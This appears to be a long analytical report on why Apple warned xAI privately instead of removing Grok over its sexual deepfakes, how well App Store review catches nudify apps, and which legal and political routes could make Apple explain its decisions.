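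The Tumblr case closely matches the part of the Grok scandal that involved children. The Internet Watch Foundation had found that people used the standalone Grok app to make sexual images of children. If Apple removed Tumblr because Tumblr's filters had missed illegal images that users uploaded, it is hard to see why Apple should have been more lenient with an app that helped people make them. Apple might answer that it had confirmed the material on Tumblr but not in Grok. Its published account of Grok doesn't mention children, so we can't tell whether that is true.

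Critics cite ICEBlock most often. iDrop News reports that Apple removed it under the same rule that would have covered humiliating pictures of women. iDrop News accepts that there was a valid case against ICEBlock, because such apps could put officers at risk, but complains that Apple set a very low bar for harm and then didn't apply it to Grok. Apple has stuck to its explanation. AppleInsider's *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker* (2026) reports that Apple told a lawmaker in September 2026 that safety had required the removals. In AppleInsider's view, Apple was never going to admit to bowing to government pressure.

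Reporting the location of immigration officers was ICEBlock's whole purpose, so its developer couldn't have satisfied Apple without giving up the app, whereas xAI could block sexual deepfakes and still have a chatbot. That is a fair reason to give xAI time to make changes. It doesn't explain why Apple was less open about Grok than about ICEBlock, whose removal it explained to the press.

The cases that look most like Grok's are those of Uber and Facebook. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Tim Cook had called in Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, in 2015. Uber had been identifying individual iPhones even after their owners deleted its app, and had hidden this from Apple's staff by disguising the code for users around Apple's headquarters. Cook threatened to remove the app, and Uber backed down. The breach was in the app's code, so Apple's engineers could inspect each new version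 to see whether Uber had stopped. They couldn't inspect Grok this way, because xAI's servers made the pictures.

In 2019 the BBC was investigating the sale of domestic workers in the Gulf through Instagram and other apps. Apple privately threatened to remove Facebook and Instagram, according to internal Facebook documents that leaked in 2021. Facebook rushed to take down accounts and posts. When the documents leaked, the Associated Press could still easily find accounts advertising maids with their ages and prices. As with Grok, Apple's threat got a quick reaction but didn't end the abuse.

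Judging from these cases, Apple seems to warn big companies in private and remove small ones in public. According to heise, critics likewise think Apple would have enforced its rules more consistently against a lone developer or a start-up. The maker of the AI photo editor reported facing expulsion that January, which fits this pattern.

But these are a few famous cases, and we know about the private warnings only because someone leaked them. Apple may privately warn small developers all the time. Popularity also doesn't always protect an app. In April 2026, Apple removed Freecash after the news site TechCrunch asked about it. The app had misled people about paying them to scroll through TikTok. According to Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2026), Freecash had peaked at number two in the US App Store, higher than Grok's rank on 9 January.

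Apple treated Grok more gently than Parler, Tumblr or ICEBlock, and about as gently as it had treated Uber and Facebook. The charge of unequal treatment is fair, but Apple had already been this lenient with companies Musk didn't own.

### Why might Apple have held back?

No document or witness has shown why Apple stopped short of removing Grok. Commentators have suggested several motives, and there is some evidence that Apple could have had each of them, but none that any of them determined its decision.

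#### The dispute with Musk

Musk had been attacking the way Apple ran the App Store for months. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 he asked why Apple wouldn't put X or Grok in its "Must Have" section, and claimed that Apple made it impossible for any AI company except OpenAI to reach number one. Apple replied that the store was "designed to be fair and free of bias".

X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI later that month. They objected to ChatGPT's place on the iPhone and accused Apple of "deprioritizing" rival chatbot apps in the App Store, according to MacRumors' *Elon Musk Sues Apple and OpenAI Over Alleged App Store Conspiracy* (2025). Constantin writes that X and xAI wanted billions of dollars, and that Apple and OpenAI denied the claims and said their arrangement had never been exclusive.

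Musk's lawsuit against Apple might well have made the company hesitate to remove Grok, since his lawyers would have used the removal against it. The lawsuit could also have pushed Apple the other way, since it had little reason to do Musk any favours. The case shows only that Apple had something to lose from removing Grok.

X and xAI (by then called SpaceXAI) dropped their claims against Apple in September 2026 without saying in their filing why they did so or whether there was a settlement, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026).

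It later emerged that SpaceXAI and Apple had a settlement agreement. OpenAI, which is still a defendant, asked to see it because its terms might undermine the remaining claims. Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms* reports that the judge ordered the companies to hand it over for private review. The court then refused OpenAI's request because it found the settlement irrelevant to the case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. The public therefore can't tell whether the settlement covers how Apple treats Grok in its store. The companies reached it months after Apple had approved the app.

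#### The Trump administration

Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge wrote in January that Cook and Google's Sundar Pichai were "terrified of Elon Musk". Daring Fireball thought they instead feared Trump, who had far more power over their companies and counted Musk as an ally. The previous August, Lopatto's *Elon Musk's gangster tech regulation comes for Apple* had described Musk's threat to sue Apple as another return on his investment in American politics.

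There is good evidence that Apple valued its relationship with Trump. When Apple announced in April that Cook would step down as chief executive, Trump posted a tribute, reprinted by Daring Fireball, in which he claimed that Cook used to call him with problems and that he had given Apple "3 or 4 BIG HELPS". Trump likes to take credit, but his account suggests that Cook thought the president's goodwill was worth having.

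Trump seems to have liked Grok as well. In a letter to the president, House Judiciary Democrats (2026) cite press reports that he "spent hours" talking to Grok during a meeting with Musk at the White House in December 2025, weeks before the scandal. The reports came out in October 2026, so Apple may not have known about the meeting when it was dealing with xAI.

None of this shows that anyone in the government contacted Apple about Grok, or that Apple's executives discussed how Trump might react. Apple also threatened to remove Grok, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were too afraid of upsetting Musk or Trump, though fear could explain why it made the threat in private.

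#### Commission

Apple takes a share of subscription payments made inside apps, so it earned money when iPhone users subscribed to Grok that way. EPIC, an American privacy group, joined a coalition that accused Apple's and Google's stores of "driving and profiting from the deepfake abuse epidemic".

Apple's fees from Grok look too small to explain much of its decision not to remove the app. Apple reportedly collected nearly $900 million in fees from all generative AI apps in 2025, about 0.2% of its revenue of more than $400 billion. Grok accounted for only part of those fees, and a short removal would have cost Apple a small fraction of that part.

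Sherman gives a much larger figure, citing an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group. She says Apple and Google made a combined $3.9 billion from nudify apps "such as Grok". This is hard to reconcile with $900 million in a year for every kind of generative AI app. The $3.9 billion may cover several years, or everything customers paid rather than just the stores' share. It may also include all the money from general chatbots like Grok, most of which has nothing to do with undressing people. It isn't good evidence of what Apple stood to lose by removing Grok.

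Another explanation is that Apple normally deals with large developers by warning them privately. It threatened Uber and Facebook in private years before Musk sued it and before Trump's second term. The lawsuit and the politics may have made Apple more cautious, but its usual practice is enough to explain a private warning.

### How commentators reacted to the letter

Before the letter came out, several writers who follow Apple had already concluded that it should remove Grok. In January, Six Colors' *Apple cowardly still has not pulled X and Grok* (2026) endorsed Lopatto's attack on Cook and Pichai. Pixel Envy's *Tim Cook and Sundar Pichai Are Cowards* quotes Lopatto's reminder that Apple, in its court fight with Epic Games, complained that a rival game store carried "offensive and sexualized" games. After making that argument in court, Apple could hardly treat sexual content in its own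 store as minor.

The letter answered one of these critics' complaints by showing that Apple had done something, but it didn't satisfy them. In *Grok’s sexual deepfakes almost got it banned from Apple’s App Store. Almost*, Hart, a reporter at The Verge, called the threat "a muted show of force" made behind closed doors while the scandal was happening in public. Hart also noted that Apple often enforces the same guidelines "with an iron fist".

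Hart also tested Grok in April, months after Apple's approval, and could still get it to make explicit images of himself and other consenting adults. Cybersecurity sources told him that they had used it to make explicit images of celebrities and politicians. Consent makes Hart's own test less alarming, but Grok had no reliable way to verify that the people in his photographs had agreed.

iDrop News was a little kinder. It still thought that Apple should have been more proactive and that the episode looked like hypocrisy, but it accepted that Apple hadn't turned "an entirely blind eye". It also doubted that the fixes deserved much credit, and suggested that the flood had slowed mainly because the novelty had worn off. If that is right, the fall in deepfakes says little about whether Apple's warning worked. It can't be the whole story, though, because iDrop News also found that Grok no longer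 seemed to comply with explicit requests to undress people.

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, asked why Apple hadn't followed through on its threat. According to the letter, Apple had threatened to remove Grok only if xAI didn't make more changes, and it decided that the changes xAI then made were enough. That only partly answers Newton's question, because Grok was still failing most of Reuters' tests in the last days of January. Apple either had better evidence than Reuters or was willing to accept a lot of failures.

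In January, most critics wanted the apps out of the stores until X and xAI had fixed them. By December, Sherman was criticising Apple and Google for continuing to host Grok at all. The longer Grok keeps making these images, the harder it is for Apple to argue that it only needed time.

### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides can agree that the pictures were vile and that Apple was entitled to remove the apps. They disagree about what removal would have achieved, and much of the answer depends on facts that Apple and xAI have but haven't published.

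The answer depends partly on how much of the abuse came from new users of the iPhone app. Apple knows how many people downloaded Grok each day in January, and xAI knows what those people asked it to make. If new users were responsible for a large share, leaving the app up for those weeks did real damage. If nearly all the abuse came from existing users and the website, removing the app would have been mostly symbolic.

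They also disagree about how xAI would have reacted. Supporters of removal think xAI would have fixed Grok sooner to get back into the store, as Tumblr did within a month. Supporters of a warning think xAI might have stopped cooperating, or fixed the iPhone app and left the website unchanged. xAI's messages to Apple would show how hard Apple had to push for each change, and whether xAI finally acted because of the threat of removal.

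The answer also depends on when Apple acted. If it first contacted xAI on 3 January and threatened removal a week later, it was fairly quick, and a private warning looks like a sensible first step. If it waited until after the senators' letter and threatened removal only in the last week of January, the worst was over before it used its strongest form of pressure.

The answer also depends on how Grok performed in Apple's own tests, if Apple ran any, on the day it approved the app. If Grok refused almost every request to undress someone, Apple no longer had a reason to remove the app. If Grok was still failing as often as it did for Reuters, Apple dropped its threat too early, and even people who prefer private warnings should think it made the wrong decision.

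## How well does App Store review catch apps that make sexual deepfakes?

On 26 January, four days before it wrote to the senators about Grok, Apple said it had removed 28 other apps that could make sexual deepfakes. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, had found the apps, and both the group and CNBC had contacted Apple the week before, according to *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps* (Sellers, 2026).

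To see whether Apple and Google had a wider problem than Grok, the Tech Transparency Project searched their app stores for words like "nudify" and "undress". It found 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could easily make sexualised images of women without their consent, according to *TTP Report* (2026), a press release from Campaign for Accountability, the non-profit that runs the project. Android Authority reports that 38 of the apps were in both stores, which makes 64 different apps. People had downloaded them more than 705 million times.

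The group could confirm only 24 of Apple's 28 removals, and Android Authority puts the number at 25. ForkLog reports that Apple later restored two of the apps after their developers fixed the problems, and that it warned developers their apps could be removed if they broke the rules. Apple did much the same in July, after San Francisco's city attorney complained about eight apps. It removed three and told 9to5Mac (*Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*) that four others had to "address policy violations or risk being removed as well". So xAI was not the only developer to get a warning first, and some of the others were much smaller.

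### The tests in April and October

In April, the Tech Transparency Project published a second investigation, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*. Using new accounts, the researchers entered seven search terms in each store and tested the first ten apps for each term. They uploaded AI-generated photographs of women who don't exist and asked the apps to undress them or put their faces on naked bodies. They used only free features, but also counted some apps that openly offered sexual templates to paying users. Of the 46 apps that Apple's searches returned, 18 could undress women, compared with 20 of the 49 from Google's.

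Apple also helped people find these apps. In three of the researchers' searches, the top result was an ad for a nudify app, and Apple sells and places those ads itself. Apple's autocomplete suggestions led the researchers to nine nudify apps. Apple removed 15 apps after the researchers and Bloomberg News told it about them, and declined to comment.

For the third investigation, the Tech Transparency Project registered two Apple accounts and two Google accounts to an imaginary 13-year-old boy, and turned on parental controls on one account of each kind. This time it used 14 search terms, including ordinary ones like "AI photo editor", and tested the first 15 results for each. *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026) reports that the four accounts could together get 135 different nudify apps.

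| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudify apps found in Apple's store | 47 | 18 of 46 tested | 61 without parental controls, 24 with them |
| Downloads, both stores | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| The apps' revenue, both stores | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
| Apple's removals | 28, according to Apple | 15 | 28 before it received the report, according to Apple |

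These figures don't show that the problem grew between January and October, because the group changed its method each time. The October test used more searches and included paid features. According to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026), the group also counted apps that could put a woman in a bikini or lingerie, and did not specify how many of the 135 could make full nudes. Apple objected to calling some of the editing apps nudify apps, although its rule against humiliating people can also cover bikini pictures.

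The one clear improvement was that Apple blocked the teenage accounts' searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude", "deepfake" and "AI NSFW". In April, adult accounts could search for all five terms, so the block may apply only to children. It didn't help much, because the researchers still found dozens of apps through the milder terms.

Parental controls cut the number of available apps from 61 to 24. The researchers approved the downloads themselves, acting as the parents, so a careful parent might have stopped some. But a parent would probably look at the age rating, which Apple sets using developers' descriptions of their own apps. MacDailyNews reports that at least one of the apps was rated suitable for nine-year-olds. The researchers could also use gift cards to buy paid features without alerting the parent account, which Apple said should not have happened.

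All of this comes from one campaigning group, but academic researchers found something similar. A team from Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from the Apple and Google stores by hand, and 109 could make nonconsensual deepfake nudes, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*. Another 16 refused only some of the team's attempts, so at most 30 refused them all.

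### How did Grok do in the same tests?

Grok was the first result for several of the April searches, so the Tech Transparency Project tested it too. Grok's iPhone and Android apps both blocked attempts to remove women's clothes, and the group left Grok out of its count.

This is some of the best evidence that Apple was right to say Grok had "substantially improved". A critic of Apple ran the same test on every app and found that Grok refused while 18 other apps in Apple's store did not. But the researchers seem to have made fairly blunt requests, and in the same month Hart got Grok to make explicit images of consenting adults.

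The researchers also got Grok's technology to produce a topless image of a clothed woman through one of the 18 apps, a chat and photo-editing app from a developer in Tokyo. The app warned users that xAI might process their pictures. The developer said he had used Grok for the images and "had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". He tightened the moderation settings and raised the app's age rating from 16 to 18, but kept using Grok.

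When Apple approved the Grok app, it approved only one of the ways an iPhone user could reach Grok's image generator. Other developers can pay to use the same technology with weaker filters, and Apple reviews each of their apps separately. Apple's dealings with xAI may have fixed the Grok app without affecting these other apps.

### Features that appear after approval

Apple's main explanation for the nudify apps in its store is "bait-and-switch". It says that it bans these apps, but that some developers add the forbidden features after their apps pass App Review. Apple says it removes developers who do this. In August it gave the same explanation for an app advertised on Meta's platforms with a deepfake of an American politician, according to iGeeksBlog's *Apple pulls an AI “nudify” app after Meta ran ads for it*.

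The explanation is plausible. Like xAI, these developers can often change what their apps do from their own servers after approval, so a developer who wants to deceive Apple only has to keep the app within the rules during review.

In November, AI Forensics published a study of a network of 444 connected apps, some of which looked like tools for pet portraits or hairstyles. The app it examined most closely came from Google's store. People who installed that app in the normal way saw ordinary photo editing, but people who arrived from a Facebook or Instagram advertisement could see tools for making sexual images, according to a Taiwanese news report, *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026). AI Forensics linked more than 84,000 advertisements to the network since January. Meta told WIRED, which investigated the same network, that it had identified just over 3,000, according to a letter to Meta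 from the Office of Senator Wyden (2026).

The figure of 444 overstates Apple's problem because it counts every app the researchers could connect to the network, including ones that were no longer available. On 11 September, 21 of them were in Apple's store and 27 were in Google's. Apple removed 19 after journalists gave it a list of the web domains involved, and AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) confirms that number. Google had removed most of the network's apps in its store before the journalists asked.

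Apple said the 19 apps followed its rules at the time of review and that the developers changed the web content afterwards. AI Forensics described something slightly different, in which the feature is there all along but only certain users see it. Apple can catch a later change by testing the app again, but it could test every week and still miss a hidden feature. To find one, Apple would have to look at how the app is advertised or work with Meta, which knows where its advertisements lead. Apple's account of the 19 apps could still be accurate, because the same network may have used both methods and AI Forensics' closest example was an Android app.

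But "bait-and-switch" doesn't explain the April results very well. The researchers found those apps by typing obvious words into the App Store's search box, and some showed sexual templates on their home screens. The developers may have added the templates after approval, but they weren't hiding them by April. Apple could have found the apps the same way, with only a phone, some made-up photographs and a few hours. It also had a chance to check three of the apps when it accepted money to advertise them.

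### How many did Apple find by itself?

Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps in the October report before receiving it, according to MacDailyNews, which cites The Guardian.

That is the same number Apple gave in January, but they are almost certainly different apps. Apple made the January removals after the researchers contacted it and the October removals before they did. The researchers also started the October investigation after publishing the first two, so they couldn't have downloaded apps that Apple removed in January unless Apple had restored them, as it is known to have done with two. The group's own count is consistent with this. By 28 September, about two weeks before it asked Apple for comment, it had noticed that 25 apps in its latest batch were gone from Apple's store, according to EconoTimes.

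Apple therefore seems to have found a fair number of these apps without the group's help, though users or other organisations may have reported them. The 28 apps would be between a third and a little under half of the 61 to 85 different apps that the two Apple accounts reached, depending on how far their results overlapped. The rest were still in the store when the report arrived. Apple had left all 28 in the store long enough for a tester posing as a 13-year-old to download them, and they kept working on the test phones after Apple removed them.

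Apple also said the researchers had used older software without its current safeguards, such as expanded parental controls and more detailed age ratings. If so, a child with an up-to-date iPhone might have reached fewer apps. But the older software doesn't explain why the apps were in the store, because Apple approves an app for the store, not for one version of the phone's software.

Nobody outside Apple can work out what share of nudify apps App Review catches, because we know roughly how many got through but not how many Apple rejected. Missing 50 in a year, for example, would be a good result if reviewers had rejected 5,000, but a bad one if they had rejected only 50. Apple told 9to5Mac in July that it had "proactively rejected many of these apps", but gave no number.

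The removals at least suggest that Apple depends heavily on outsiders to find these apps. By its own figures, it removed 65 apps in 2026 after researchers, journalists or San Francisco's city attorney pointed them out: 28 in January, 15 in April, three in July and 19 in November. That equals nearly a fifth of the 360 apps Apple removed for sexual content of any sort in 2025, even though the outsiders were looking for only one kind of app.

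### What did the October rule change add?

Apple changed its guidelines on 16 October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked for comment on its third report. Three days is very little time for a large company to write new rules, so Apple was probably already working on them, though the report may have sped up the change.

Apple requires apps to prevent and remove nonconsensual intimate imagery, and it also tightened its rule against "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features". According to 林, the new text bars apps from concealing their purpose during review and revealing harmful features after approval.

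Neither ban was really new, and Sherman suggests the change could be "empty talk". That is a little harsh, because a specific rule helps when a developer disputes what is banned. The maker of an app that undresses people can no longer argue that whether it is "just plain creepy" is a matter of taste, and a developer who changes an app's web content after approval can't easily say there was nothing to declare.

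But Apple didn't promise to test apps again after approving them, or to check what users see when they arrive from an advertisement. A developer who was already lying to App Review won't stop just because the rule against lying is clearer. We can't tell from the 19 apps Apple removed about two weeks later whether the new wording works, since at least most of them were in the store before it took effect.

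The rule on hidden features would not have caught Grok either, because xAI never hid that Grok could edit photos. The part about intimate imagery applies to Grok much more directly.

### Where does the $3.9 billion come from?

The January and April totals for the nudify apps' earnings were each a little over $100 million, and the October total was $3.9 billion. All three come from AppMagic, a company that estimates app sales, and cover the apps' revenue across both stores. Sherman's article wrongly describes them as what Apple and Google earned. Even if the stores took 30% of the $3.9 billion, Apple and Google would have earned about $1.2 billion between them, probably over the whole life of the apps.

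The October total is so much larger mainly because the apps were different. In January the average app had made less than $2 million and been downloaded about 11 million times. In October the averages were about $29 million and 41 million downloads. Searches for "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator" would have brought up popular general-purpose apps, and the group counted any that could put a woman in a bikini. Most of their customers were probably paying for ordinary photo editing, so the $3.9 billion is a fair measure of the apps' size but a very poor measure of spending on sexual deepfakes.

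The April figure excludes Grok. It is unclear whether the other two include it, although Sherman implies that the October one does.

### What would a reviewer have to check?

A nudify app's only purpose is to undress people in photos, and no filter would make it acceptable, so a reviewer who has seen it do this has no reason to allow it. Detecting this function is harder, because the reviewer may have to pay for locked features, look at the developer's website and advertisements, and check the app again after approval.

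Reviewers already know that a chatbot like Grok can generate images. They have to test how reliably it refuses requests for sexual deepfakes and decide how many failures are too many, and Apple has never published a threshold.

Many of the apps in these investigations fall somewhere between the two. The same face-swapping software that harmlessly puts someone's head on an astronaut can be used abusively to put it on a naked body. The maker of one such app, which Apple had been advertising, told the Tech Transparency Project that it was "not previously aware of this specific scenario" and had added safeguards. That may be true, but an app reviewer could test for it in a few minutes with two pictures.

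Reviewers may also have to decide whether to approve apps that have stopped producing nudity but still put women in revealing clothes, which a check for nudity alone would pass. Two apps in Google's store produced nude or topless images of women in January, but by the April report they would only show women in bikinis. Grok changed in roughly the same way, from producing nudity in mid-January to producing mostly revealing clothes in the spring.

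## Who can make Apple explain its decisions?

The public learned what Apple had decided about X and Grok roughly eleven weeks after the senators did, and only because NBC News obtained Apple's letter. By the end of January, Apple, Musk's companies and three Senate offices all knew at least part of the story, but they had no obligation to announce it and did not do so.

Several bodies could get more out of Apple, though they have produced very little about Grok so far:

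| Route | Who can use it | What it can compel | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senator's letter | Any senator | Nothing | Apple's private reply in January |
| A committee subpoena | A congressional committee, usually through its majority | Documents and testimony | Nothing yet on Grok |
| California's deepfake law | People shown in the images, and public prosecutors | Damages, penalties and court orders, plus documents if a case goes ahead | Three app removals and a public statement, after a warning letter |
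| The EU's Digital Services Act | Developers and the European Commission | Reasons for developers, answers for the Commission, regular public reports | General figures |
| The press | Any journalist with a source | Nothing | The only published sentences of Apple's letter |

### Letters and subpoenas

Apple can ignore a senator's letter or answer it vaguely. A Senate committee can also issue a subpoena, which is a legal order to hand over documents or testify. If a company refuses, the Senate can refer it for prosecution or ask a court to enforce the order.

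A misleading answer is also riskier in a committee investigation, where lying is a federal crime. That law probably doesn't cover a letter to three senators acting on their own.

Letters can still work when the company wants to talk. In 2023 Wyden said in an open letter to the Justice Department that governments were spying on iPhone owners through push notifications. According to AppleInsider, Apple confirmed this almost gratefully, because it had not been allowed to reveal the practice until Wyden did. Apple had no such reason to welcome questions about Grok.

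Members of Congress have asked Apple about deepfake apps before. A bipartisan group wrote to Cook in 2024, after Apple removed three apps that the technology news site 404 Media had reported to it. Senator Ossoff's office (2026) published another letter to Apple about nudify apps in April. These letters may have kept pressure on Apple, but the same kinds of apps continued to appear in its store.

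### The letters of November 2026

On 18 November, Senators Wyden, Markey and Luján wrote to Apple, Google and Meta. According to Wyden's announcement, they doubt whether Apple and Google can monitor apps after approval, "identify repeat offenders" and "disrupt coordinated networks". MacDailyNews reports that the senators want answers by 9 December on how the companies vet AI image tools and enforce age limits.

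The senators' questions have become much more specific since January. In their letter to Meta (Senator Wyden's office, 2026), they ask for yearly totals of the nudify advertisements Meta has rejected, removed or restricted since 2022, and how many of those actions Meta began on its own rather than after an outside report. They also ask whether Meta checks features that appear only after installation, cost money or come from a developer's server. If Apple answered the same questions about apps, we would know much more about how well App Review works.

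The question about repeat offenders comes from the case of KeLing Technology, a company registered in Hong Kong. WIRED found apparent links between KeLing and the network of 444 apps. Meta said it had banned KeLing from advertising in 2025, but that the company had kept trying to advertise by other means. Apple's harshest penalty, expelling a developer, has the same weakness if the developer can come back under another name.

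The senators also ask Meta what it has shared through Lantern, a programme in which technology companies warn one another about abuse. Meta's answer could show whether other companies had received warnings about these apps before journalists found them, so it might reveal something about Apple even if Apple says little.

Apple's only known response is the press statement about removing 28 apps and the researchers' older software. In MacDailyNews' summary, Apple doesn't explain how it finds apps that add nudify features after approval. No written answer to the senators was public by early December, a few days before the deadline.

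Even a full answer might stay private, as Apple's January reply did until NBC's story. The easiest way to make Apple's explanations public is for the senators to publish the replies, which doesn't require a subpoena or a new law. They may worry, though, that companies will write less if they expect publication.

### What the new majorities change

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. They will then be able to issue subpoenas through the committees they lead.

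Democrats are already targeting Apple over a separate issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who is likely to chair the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, has asked Apple and other donors for records about Trump's planned White House ballroom. Apple pledged $25 million to the project, according to MacDailyNews' *Democrats target Apple over $25 million donation to White House State Ballroom* (2026). The companies could face subpoenas if they don't cooperate.

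The same article says that Democrats also plan to examine Apple's relationship with tracking apps "used by" Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The phrase probably refers to apps for tracking the agency's officers, such as ICEBlock, because the article's commentary defends Apple's removal of such apps. An investigation of that decision could show who at Apple decides whether to remove a politically sensitive app, and who outside the company can speak to them. That would help in judging how Apple treated Grok, even if the committee never asked about it.

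The article mentions Grok only in connection with Trump's reported use of it to plan operations against Venezuela's president. There is no sign yet of a subpoena about Grok's deepfakes or App Review.

If a committee wanted Apple's records, the most useful would be its dated rejection notices to xAI, any test results, and the messages in which Apple's staff discussed removal. The committee would need a legislative purpose, which shouldn't be hard to find. The senators told Meta that the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law against sharing intimate images without consent, had not stopped the advertising of apps that make such images. They described this as a possible gap in federal law.

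MacDailyNews predicts that the Democrats' investigations will produce headlines and legal bills but no meaningful reform. That judgment is partisan, but committees have limited time, and a $25 million donation to the president's ballroom is an easier subject for a hearing than how Apple tests image generators.

### San Francisco's letters

In July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters, which are formal warnings before possible legal action. TechSpot reports that the letters named eight apps in Apple's store and five in Google's, and gave the companies 28 days to explain how they would comply. Otherwise, the city could seek penalties of at least $25,000 per violation.

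Chiu also asked the companies to stop processing payments for the developers and to review their stores regularly to keep replacement apps out. His request went further than the senators' in January because it covered how Apple checks its store as well as what it does about particular apps.

Google removed all five of its apps. Apple removed three and began expelling their developers, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*. Apple also warned the developers of four others, but its statement doesn't mention the eighth app. It may have found nothing wrong with that app or still been looking into it.

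It is unclear what Apple told the city by the August deadline. The city doesn't appear to have sued, and in December Sherman was still urging state attorneys general to act against the app stores.

Chiu had helped create the law behind the letters. He sponsored the bill because existing law didn't cover companies that help deepfake sites operate, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 621 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The bill's author wanted to reach everyone who would "facilitate and platform" such sites. The bill became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, as the wave of Grok deepfakes was growing.

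The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) lets a person shown in a sexual deepfake sue anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" its creation and disclosure. Public prosecutors can also sue, without having to prove that anyone suffered actual harm.

Knowledge is usually hard to prove, so the law lets a victim or a prosecutor send a company evidence that it is providing services to a "deepfake pornography service". If the company doesn't take all necessary steps to stop within 30 days, the court will presume that it broke the law. San Francisco's 28-day deadline was two days shorter than this period.

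TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed this part of the bill even after the bill's supporters had accepted some of the group's changes. One reasonable objection is that a store has a month after such a notice to decide whether an app is illegal, and its safest choice is to remove the app even if the evidence is weak. Little would be lost if the app only undresses people, but the developer of a general photo editor could lose a legitimate business.

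The penalties may not worry Apple much. The law doesn't define a violation. If a court counted each app as one, eight apps would cost Apple $200,000, but the total could be far higher if it counted every picture. A court order to check the store regularly would probably matter more to Apple than the money.

### Could Apple's finding count as knowledge?

The 30-day presumption probably doesn't help anyone who wants to sue Apple over Grok. A deepfake pornography service is one whose "primary purpose" is to make sexually explicit deepfakes, and Grok is a general chatbot. Even the makers of some face-swapping apps in San Francisco's letters might dispute that this is their apps' primary purpose, although 9to5Mac quotes a report that one of the apps advertised "free and uncensored" videos.

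But the ban on knowing facilitation isn't limited to such services, so a prosecutor could try to use it without the presumption. No court seems to have tested the legal argument that follows.

San Francisco has already argued that the app stores may be knowingly facilitating illegal activity, according to ChannelNews' *Apple and Google Face Demand to Remove AI ‘Nudify’ Apps*. With Grok, a prosecutor could cite Apple's own letter as evidence that it knew about the problem. Apple told three senators that it had found Grok "out of compliance", and it had kept distributing the app while it waited for a better version. That would make it harder for Apple to say it didn't know what the app was doing, as a store with a huge number of apps often can.

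Apple would have some good replies. An app can break a store rule without breaking the law, and the published sentences don't identify the rule. California's law covers only nudity and sexual conduct, so a finding about humiliating bikini pictures wouldn't show that Apple knew of anything the law prohibits. The law also requires someone to have disclosed the picture, and many Grok app users may have kept theirs private. Apple could also say that it was pressing xAI to stop the abuse rather than helping it.

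The letter alone would probably not be enough. It would be more useful alongside any internal Apple records showing that reviewers had seen Grok make nude pictures of real people and that Apple knew users were sharing them.

Treating such findings as evidence of guilt would give Apple a reason to look less closely or write less down. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by protecting only those app stores that find a serious violation, act on it within a fixed time and report what they did.

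Section 230, a federal law from 1996, could defeat the claim before a court considered these questions. It generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provided. Apple would argue that xAI provided Grok and that Apple only distributed it. California's law exempts anything that Section 230 protects.

Section 230 may protect Apple less when it processes payments. In 2022 a federal judge in California held that the law protected Apple from claims about hosting casino-style games but not from claims about processing payments for illegal gambling. That was a trial court's ruling on a different kind of harm, but it may explain why San Francisco so heavily emphasised Apple's share of in-app payments. With Grok, the argument would cover only paying users, since Apple processed no payments from people who used it for free.

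### Documents from lawsuits

A lawsuit can be useful even if Apple wins, because the other side can usually demand internal documents, including ones Apple would never put in a transparency report. When Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple over its store rules, the evidence included a message in which an Apple fraud engineer compared App Review to bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight.

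X and xAI's case against Apple might have brought out records of how Apple reviewed Grok, but they dropped their claims in September. The lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon against SpaceX now look more promising. Apple must have told xAI why it rejected Grok, so SpaceX should have those messages, and the states can ask for them without suing Apple. They have good reason to, because a warning from Apple in January would help to show that xAI knew its safeguards weren't working. However, the court might keep the messages sealed.

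Other state attorneys general could investigate Apple directly, and many can demand documents before deciding whether to sue. In May, EPIC (2026) joined a coalition of 55 organisations that asked attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google. In its letter (UltraViolet, 2026), the coalition complains that neither company explained why it had left up some of the apps that researchers reported in January. Sherman points to a $17 billion settlement with Meta in August as proof of what attorneys general can achieve together. That case was about social media addiction, so it shows their strength but not that they would win against an app store.

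### The Digital Services Act

The European Union has the most detailed rules on explaining decisions. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, Apple must give a developer a statement of reasons if it removes their app for being illegal or breaking the store's rules. The statement must give the facts, the rule and the ways to appeal. Apple must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission, and publish figures on its moderation twice a year.

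It is less clear whether Apple owes a statement of reasons for rejecting an update. The law defines content moderation broadly to include measures that affect the "availability" of what users provide, and a rejection keeps the new version from being available. But the duty to give reasons covers listed restrictions such as removal, demotion and suspension, and rejecting a version that never reached the store doesn't fit that list very well.

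If Apple had removed Grok in Europe, it would have had to give xAI its reasons and send a statement to the database. A warning almost certainly falls outside this duty because it doesn't restrict anything, so Apple probably didn't have to publish anything when it only threatened removal. A company can therefore avoid the law's openness rules by settling the matter privately, even when the violation is serious.

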